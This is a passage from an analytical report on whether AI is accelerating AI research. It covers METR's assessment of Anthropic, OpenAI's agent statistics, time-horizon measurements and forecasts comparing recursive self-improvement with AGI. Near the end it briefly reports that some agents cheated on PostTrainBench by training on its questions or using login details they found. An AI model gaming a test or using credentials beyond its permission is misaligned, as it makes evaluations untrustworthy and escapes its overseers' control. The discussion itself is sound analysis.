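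The main evidence that METR could publish is a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI maintains. The index puts models on a single scale even if they have not all attempted the same benchmarks. Each model gets a number for its ability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and another for how steeply scores rise with ability. These numbers are chosen together to fit all the known scores as closely as possible.

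Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, and a model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the difficulty. On a typical S-shaped curve, a model with an ability of 140 might score 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 would score 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 50 percent on the hard one. If a new model was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50 percent, its ability is 150, and researchers can compare it with an old model that was tested only on the easy one.

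The method becomes less precise as benchmarks saturate. On the same curve, models with abilities of 190 and 200 would score about 98 and 99 percent on the hard benchmark. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Comparing growth rates also assumes that a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If later points are easier to gain, the index will show an acceleration that hasn't happened.

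### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval assumes that METR analysed the data correctly. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. It also says the true acceleration could be smaller if the historical rate was unusually slow. A company that was slow before October 2025 could look much faster afterwards just by returning to a normal pace.

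The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the record of Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability, with Claude Mythos, and progress at the old rate otherwise. Recent internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

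*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, warns that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its own benchmarks than for Epoch's. Such a bias would look like acceleration only if it had grown over time. The paper also suggests that Mythos may have been an unusually large model, in which case the jump could be temporary. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

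### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives only about 1.3 times for the estimate that includes all developers.

METR calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore mostly observed people working faster with AI.

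Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve through better software and larger training runs. If only software progress speeds up, it has to more than double for the total to double. For example, if the two used to contribute equally, software progress has to triple. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
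2. Better software requires both labour and computers for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

A factor of 10 here means that each researcher in effect gets ten days for every calendar day, which is more useful than having ten colleagues. Cotra finds that this figure fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

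Squaring the factor assumes that labour and computers are equally important. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labour accounts for only a third of research output. On that estimate, the factor would have to be cubed, and 8 to 27 times as much labour would be needed even before easy ideas run out. If 27 is implausibly high, computers may limit research less than Ho and Whitfill thought, or AI may also help researchers choose better experiments. The doubling could also be an overestimate.

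### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

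Bottlenecks matter most for predicting what happens next. In the growth models, a shortage of computers for experiments is one of the main things that could stop self-improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot verify this. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

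Other details of the arrangement affect how much trust it deserves. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which suggests it is honest but doesn't replace the missing evidence.

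Even limited access showed that Anthropic's researchers thought the company might be closer to a threshold in its safety policy than its public report suggested. That report, published in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the policy's threshold. The statement was defensible, but Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the company had already exceeded 2. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

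### OpenAI's figures on its research agents

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what its agents do each day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. In OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), the median was $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

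These figures measure inputs, and they show only that researchers find agents worth running. The November report also estimates how often the agents succeed. In October, agents working without help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

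An overall success rate can rise because agents get better or because researchers give them different work. If agents did only monitoring and serving code, in equal amounts, their success rate would be 52 percent. If researchers then made monitoring three-quarters of the work because agents succeed at it more often, the rate would rise to about 66 percent, although the agents had not improved at either task. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks, which would hide improvement. A doubling in seven months is large enough that better agents probably explain much of it, but the tasks were not held constant.

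According to the September report, OpenAI made such estimates by using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and grouping the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the ones that call for the most judgement. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Use of agents had grown in every category of research work, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

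OpenAI also reports some evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI does not know of another human-run channel where those questions went instead. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, though nobody has measured how much research time this saved.

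A rise in research output is harder to find in the data. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI warns that its computing power had also grown a great deal. Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong forum user, argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the November figures count against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. Researchers' use of AI had risen about 900 percent since July, and lines of code per contributor had also grown sharply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 reasons that if AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, OpenAI's slightly weaker models should have had a visible effect too.

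The objection is reasonable but far from decisive. Even if computers limit the number of experiments, AI could speed up progress by helping researchers choose better ones or make fewer mistakes. The two companies may also use AI differently. Still, one would expect such a levelling-off if a shortage of computers had begun to matter more than a shortage of labour.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

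Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure may be too low, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's code, and the code not attributed to Claude includes files that other programs generated.

The share of code that Claude writes is a weak measure of research speed, even when the figure is accurate. If Claude wrote all the code at the pace engineers used to, its share would be 100 percent but research would be no faster. The share also counts every line equally, though a one-line change to a training run can matter more than thousands of lines of internal tools.

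The amount of code is a better measure of speed than the share is. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to the job.

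Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes 30 percent of the time on a project and AI reduces that time to zero, the project finishes about 1.4 times as fast. Other steps may take longer, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck.

Anthropic also surveyed its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent, out of 130, thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each real hour, in meetings and thinking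 as well as coding. The article describes this as very unlikely.

A more informative study by Anthropic examined judgement, which critics most often say models lack. Its researchers found 129 moments when a person had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, then had models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the person's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. For 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

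If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds of moment, a model with these rates would do better than the researcher about 42 percent of the time, and a company would not hand over its research decisions at that rate. But the rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months suggests that judgement is improving too, although an AI judge might favour answers that resemble its own.

Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than critics think. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, automating the routine work could speed up AI progress considerably even if people still choose the direction. METR's finding fits this account, since progress seems to have accelerated while AI still could not do the most important parts of training by itself.

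### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of how much work AI can do unaided is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that it can complete half the time. METR works it out in four steps:

1. People attempt a large set of tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases.
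4. The time horizon is the point at which the curve passes 50 percent.

A model with a time horizon of 12 hours succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though it may finish them much faster. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The eightfold increase in the last year is equivalent to a doubling every four months. According to Anthropic, the earlier trend was a doubling every seven months.

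By the spring of 2026, METR had put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. It has since added new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Part of the difficulty is cost. Timing three people on a task that takes a month of 160 working hours would cost $48,000 at $100 an hour, and a test needs many such tasks. A month-long task is also more likely to involve choices with no single right answer, so an expert has to grade the result. The update includes tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's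 staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Ability on verifiable tasks has meanwhile kept growing exponentially. A time horizon measured on these tasks may therefore overstate how close AI is to doing research on its own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the shadow evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

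### Whether RSI escapes the human yardstick

An attraction of RSI as a target is that its definition doesn't compare AI with people. Yet most of the numbers that researchers use to track it do:

| Measure | What it compares AI with |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The time people take on the same tasks |
| OpenAI's success rates | Tasks grouped by estimated human time |
| Anthropic's staff poll | What researchers would produce without AI |
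| Anthropic's study of judgement | Researchers' actual decisions |
| Growth of a capability index | The company's earlier rate of progress |
| Swap test | An earlier version of the improver |

In an earlier evaluation, METR compared AI agents with 61 machine-learning experts on seven research tasks. It reasoned that if agents did much worse than experts with the same time and resources, they probably could not automate the experts' work.

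These measures also depend on which humans are timed. Suppose a repair takes the person who wrote the program two hours and a newcomer eight. A model that succeeds at such repairs half the time has a time horizon of either two hours or eight, depending on whom METR times. The objection to AGI as a target, that "human level" has no fixed value, therefore applies equally to a claim that AI can do a day's work.

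But the doubling time is less sensitive than the time horizons themselves to whether tasks are timed with experts or newcomers. If newcomers took four times as long as experts on every task, switching between the groups would change every time horizon by a factor of four and leave the doubling time the same. The doubling time would change only if that ratio varied with task length, which is possible, since familiarity with a project may matter more over a month than over an hour.

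METR and Anthropic compare AI only with the people whose work it may take over, so LeCun's objection to human ability as a standard of generality doesn't apply to their comparisons. These comparisons count against the claim that RSI needs no human baseline, but not against the claim that it needs a much narrower one than AGI does.

### Measures that need no human baseline

A capability index can be built entirely from models' scores, without data on how well people do. The 1.9 still depends slightly on human performance, because it compares recent progress with a period when people did more of the research. That baseline comes from one company's history, not from a standard of intelligence, and later assessments could compare each year with the one before. But people choose the benchmarks in the index, so it measures progress at things that people thought worth testing.

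Researchers can also look for acceleration outside AI companies. For METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. This method doesn't require estimating how long a person would have needed for each discovery. But these records show the effects of using AI, which could grow quickly even if AI were not speeding up its own development.

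Revenue has a similar weakness. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But he notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and that Anthropic's share of the total has risen. Such a shift can raise the combined growth rate even if neither company is speeding up. For example, if one company starts with 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other grows 10-fold, total revenue will grow about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

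The number of human interventions is a closer measure of RSI. OpenAI already records how often a researcher has to step in before an agent succeeds, and in a fully automated laboratory that number would be zero, regardless of how good human researchers were. To indicate RSI, it would have to fall for choosing research directions as well as for coding. The resulting models would also have to keep improving, because a company could reach zero if its staff just stopped checking the work.

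## What forecasters predict for each target, and whether one leads to the other

No AI company can yet do without its researchers, and precise forecasts of when AI could replace them are only a few years old. Forecasts of AGI go back decades. For both targets, the predicted date depends heavily on how the forecaster defines the event.

### How wording moves the dates

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines would be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

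An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption cannot explain the 69-year gap, because respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would do. Perhaps people imagine something small when they read "task" and a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation". The change over time is more informative than either date, since the wording stayed the same. A year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164, so both dates had moved closer to the present.

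Respondents gave these answers before the first reasoning models appeared, so they are now mostly of historical interest. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), put the date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" at 2040 to 2050. The term meant machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than beating people at everything. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues think the narrow conditions such sites use probably make their dates earlier.

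Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three events that forecasters often call by one name: a capability first exists, companies deploy it widely, and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. But definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

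In a newer survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that would be about 6 percent a year. AI solved one within about a year, taking 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. This early success is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the panel's slower forecasts, most of which were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. But it is only one result, in a field that suits AI unusually well, so it doesn't show that the panel is too cautious about everything.

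The same panel's forecasts are easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after an error about a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgements. Predicting that 30 percent of a panel will call progress "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 30 percent chance. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, which repeated a question from the first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question is the best way to tell whether forecasters have changed their minds or are responding to different wording.

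### Dates for automated AI research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" at 60 percent or more by the end of 2028, and at 30 percent by 2027. He means a system so powerful that "it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* quotes this forecast and puts the chance below 10 percent, but says it could happen by 2036. It objects mainly that Clark's evidence shows AI automating parts of the work, such as coding and tuning small models, while building a successor requires control of the whole process.

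Small errors could add up over such a long process. If a project had 20 steps and an AI got each one right 95 percent of the time, it would get all of them right only 36 percent of the time. A system that noticed its mistakes could repeat the failed steps and do much better. The risk is greater for mistakes it doesn't notice, as when agents in the shadow evaluations accepted weak datasets as good evidence.

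The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts separate dates for several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. SAR is a version of RSI, and TED-AI is a demanding version of AGI.

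The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little. In November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

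METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given that speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

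Keeping only the matching runs is a reasonable way to update, but those runs come from the part of the model that its makers had thought least likely and had been least able to check. They could not determine why the model had been wrong. Several of the simpler methods also rely on Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and asks why anyone should be so sensitive to a few points on one graph.

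Before November, the group had predicted the direction of progress well but expected it to happen too fast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automated its own development during 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median estimates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

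Patel also changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, possibly only months. Like the AI Futures Project, he cites the METR assessment, so the two forecasts are not independent.

Where people work may also affect their forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but their employers benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence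 of why researchers hold each view than of how common it is.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared their forecasts in November on Patel's podcast. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50 percent, and Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. In the conversation itself, Erdil says 10 to 20 percent over the next three years.

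Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that this will happen in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and he thinks current weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly.

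Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he gives an explosion before 2029 a 20 percent chance. If an explosion would bring full automation with it, the other 30 percentage points needed for even odds by 2040 must come from other routes. This implies a roughly 38 percent chance of full automation by 2040 even if no explosion happens before 2029. He therefore doesn't regard RSI as the only way to reach general ability. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

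What happens by 2029 will not settle which of them is the better forecaster. Suppose someone now considers a forecast of 50 percent and one of 20 percent equally credible. If the explosion happens, the odds in favour of the higher forecast become 50 to 20, so that person should have about 71 percent confidence in it. If it doesn't happen, the odds in favour of the lower forecast become 80 to 50, or only about 62 percent confidence. Earlier evidence, such as whether progress keeps accelerating when computing power doesn't, would help more.

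### Would automated AI research produce general ability?

Patel gives the most detailed recent argument that it would. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI does best where a computer can check the results, as its successes in mathematics show.
2. Much of AI research is like this. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how efficiently it trains.
3. AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers.
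4. Large numbers of such systems would fit as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year.
5. Better ways of learning help in many fields, so this progress would soon produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field.

Many people object to the comparison with mathematics because AI has mostly proved results, and has rarely posed deep questions or opened new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof partly because it helps them understand something, but an AI company mainly wants a method that works. He cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If important advances come from persistence and combining known ideas, AI might make them without much originality.

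The fourth step would require much faster progress than any observed so far. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so progress would have to run at about six times its average pace over that period. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a little under two times.

The fifth step matters most for the choice between AGI and RSI, and Patel defends it with two examples in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those methods also spread to other tasks. Patel therefore expects an AI that improves learning methods to bring improvements well beyond its own research.

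Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, says this leaves out the hard part, which is turning a vague ability into a measurement that a system cannot game and finding the data for it. Patel suggests measurements that don't depend on any particular design, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. On data, he describes a study he helped fund, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

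The study is a good answer to Wu for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It is less informative about the later stages, where a company may need examples of good legal advice and someone able to recognise it. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish AI software, where an AI can quickly test a change, from biology, where advances may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general.

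Patel's example also shows how uneven progress can be. He describes GPT-6 as still narrow because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. By his account, the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-6 made AI better at nearly everything without making it general. Another advance of that size might make it general, but he needs a reason to think it would fill the gaps the last one left. The best candidate for filling them is a method that lets AI learn on the job, which would help in every occupation at once.

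Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of the early part of Patel's argument. He finds it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least architecture and data selection for today's kind of model. He also expects superhuman engineering and rapidly falling costs. But he thinks these advances will make experiments easier without making models "dramatically different in nature", and he doubts that models will gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

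Lambert adds in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the research AI can automate is too narrow to speed up progress greatly when each further gain from larger models requires exponentially more resources. Automation might then only keep progress going at its usual rate. He and Patel agree on much of what AI will do inside laboratories, but they disagree about whether the missing abilities require ideas that faster experiments won't produce.

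Salvaggio attributes AI's recent gains to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful patterns more likely. This works well for code and mathematics, but progress there doesn't show that models are improving at everything else self-improvement needs. He also worries that many copies of one model will converge on the same ideas.

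AI has also improved at ordinary office work, which suggests that its gains don't come only from checkable tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues describe this as a rising tide rather than a series of waves that each hit a few tasks.

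That is good evidence against the strongest version of Salvaggio's view, and some support for Patel's claim that improvements spread. But the study covers only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, and success means work of minimally sufficient quality, which is far below the level of the best expert in every field. Gains could also be broad but much larger on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

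### From the laboratory to the job market

Even if automated research produced general ability, people might not lose their jobs soon afterwards. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will "suddenly put us all out of work". He compares AI with electricity, which people had to turn into useful products and then reorganise their work around. Sarma and colleagues write that large productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power.

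AI can spread faster than electricity did, because companies deliver it over existing networks. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But getting access to a tool is only the first step in reorganising a company around it, so the comparison with electricity still partly holds.

Narayanan and Patel could both be right, since Narayanan is talking about employment and Patel about ability. Narayanan's framework gives only limited reassurance about RSI, because he says it holds unless some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, and he names RSI as a possible cause. His claim that no laboratory milestone will displace everyone therefore needs separate support, such as the time it takes to change laws, buildings and habits. These delays seem likely to matter more for a hospital or a building site than for work that customers already buy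 over the internet.

### Does AI research need general ability first?

RSI might also come after much of AGI, because doing research well may require broad ability. On another of Patel's podcasts, three AI researchers predicted when three milestones would be reached. Lambert had GPT-6 Astra summarize their answers, and he reproduces the summary. All the timelines start from the date of the interview.

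| Researcher | AI does ordinary white-collar work for a month | AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | AI beats top experts at all computer-based work |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | About 1 year, with uneven ability | About 2 years | 3 to 4 years |
| Beren Millidge | About 3 years for full generality, 80 to 90 percent of it sooner | Finds 2 years plausible | About 5 years in areas that laboratories focus on |
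| Charlie O'Neill | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years |

O'Neill expects AI that can do general office work to arrive years before AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. He thinks the hard part of research is absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next. Fully automating research would presumably take longer still. If he is right, a forecaster who waited for RSI would miss the arrival of AI that meets some common definitions of AGI.

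Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed similarly distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Lambert expects experiments to become ten times as fast but does not expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses, because, he says, much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards.

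Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite order. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's, have unmatched data on it, and would gain a large competitive advantage by automating it. AI research also doesn't require many of the skills other jobs do, such as calming an angry customer or interpreting a tax treaty.

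Whether RSI or AGI is more likely to come first depends partly on how AGI is defined. If it is defined by human cognitive abilities, it requires much of what RSI requires, since an AI that ran a research programme for months would need reasoning, planning and long-term memory, or good substitutes for them. If AGI is defined by paid work, it would also have to do many jobs outside AI research, so RSI could come well before it and might help to produce it.

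How much general ability AI needs also depends on how much of the work people keep. A company could make progress much faster by letting AI run experiments while a few experts chose the direction. This would require far less general ability than an AI that could do all of a researcher's work, but it would not be RSI by Clark's definition.

### RSI and AGI as forecasting questions

Mowshowitz observes that RSI is not one moment, although he finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. The definitions that a forecasting question could use differ a good deal:

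| Definition of the milestone | Main difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|
| AI could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved (Clark) | AI can meet it without ever building one |
| A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones (Lifland and colleagues) | No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive (Patel's guests) | Someone has to estimate what they would have produced without AI |
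| AI beats the human baseline on PostTrainBench, a test of improving small models | A system could pass without choosing a research direction |

A reader of *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* proposes the PostTrainBench test as one possible meaning of RSI. It is the easiest meaning to check, but some agents have cheated on the test by training on its questions or using login details they found. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees described the general problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion people are worried about. Lifland and colleagues had the same trouble with METR's time horizon, since they don't know what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

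The State of AI Report (2026) comes closer to a testable prediction. It predicts that within a year an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research, given equal time and computing power. For AGI, it predicts only "AGI 2027." Vague wording makes predictions harder to grade, and even specific ones are often only partly right. The report's graders scored its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, three misses and five "partials".

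Building on that prediction, a question about RSI might read:

> By the end of 2029, will an independent evaluator report that an AI team, working for 90 days without human help, produced a better model than a human-led team with the same starting model and computing budget, and that the new model then did better than the old one as a researcher under equal conditions?

The last condition is a form of swap test, meant to ensure that the process is recursive. People could still argue about whether the human team may use AI. Banning it would make the contest too easy for the AI team, because no leading laboratory now works without AI. If the human team can use it, the AI team has to show that people add nothing. People could also dispute the tests that define a "better" model, and whether a result with small models applies to the largest ones.

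A question about AGI might read:

> By the end of 2029, will one AI system, without human help, complete month-long assignments in at least 45 of 50 randomly chosen computer-based occupations, at least as well as the median of three experienced professionals, according to graders who don't know who did the work?

Some people would object that this test leaves out physical work, or that experienced professionals are a higher standard than typical adults. Chollet could object that the system might have practised similar assignments in training. Luck could also affect the result. A system that could do 85 percent of such occupations would pass about 22 percent of the time, and one that could do 90 percent would pass about 62 percent of the time. Paying three professionals in each occupation $100 an hour for 160 hours each would cost $2.4 million in total.

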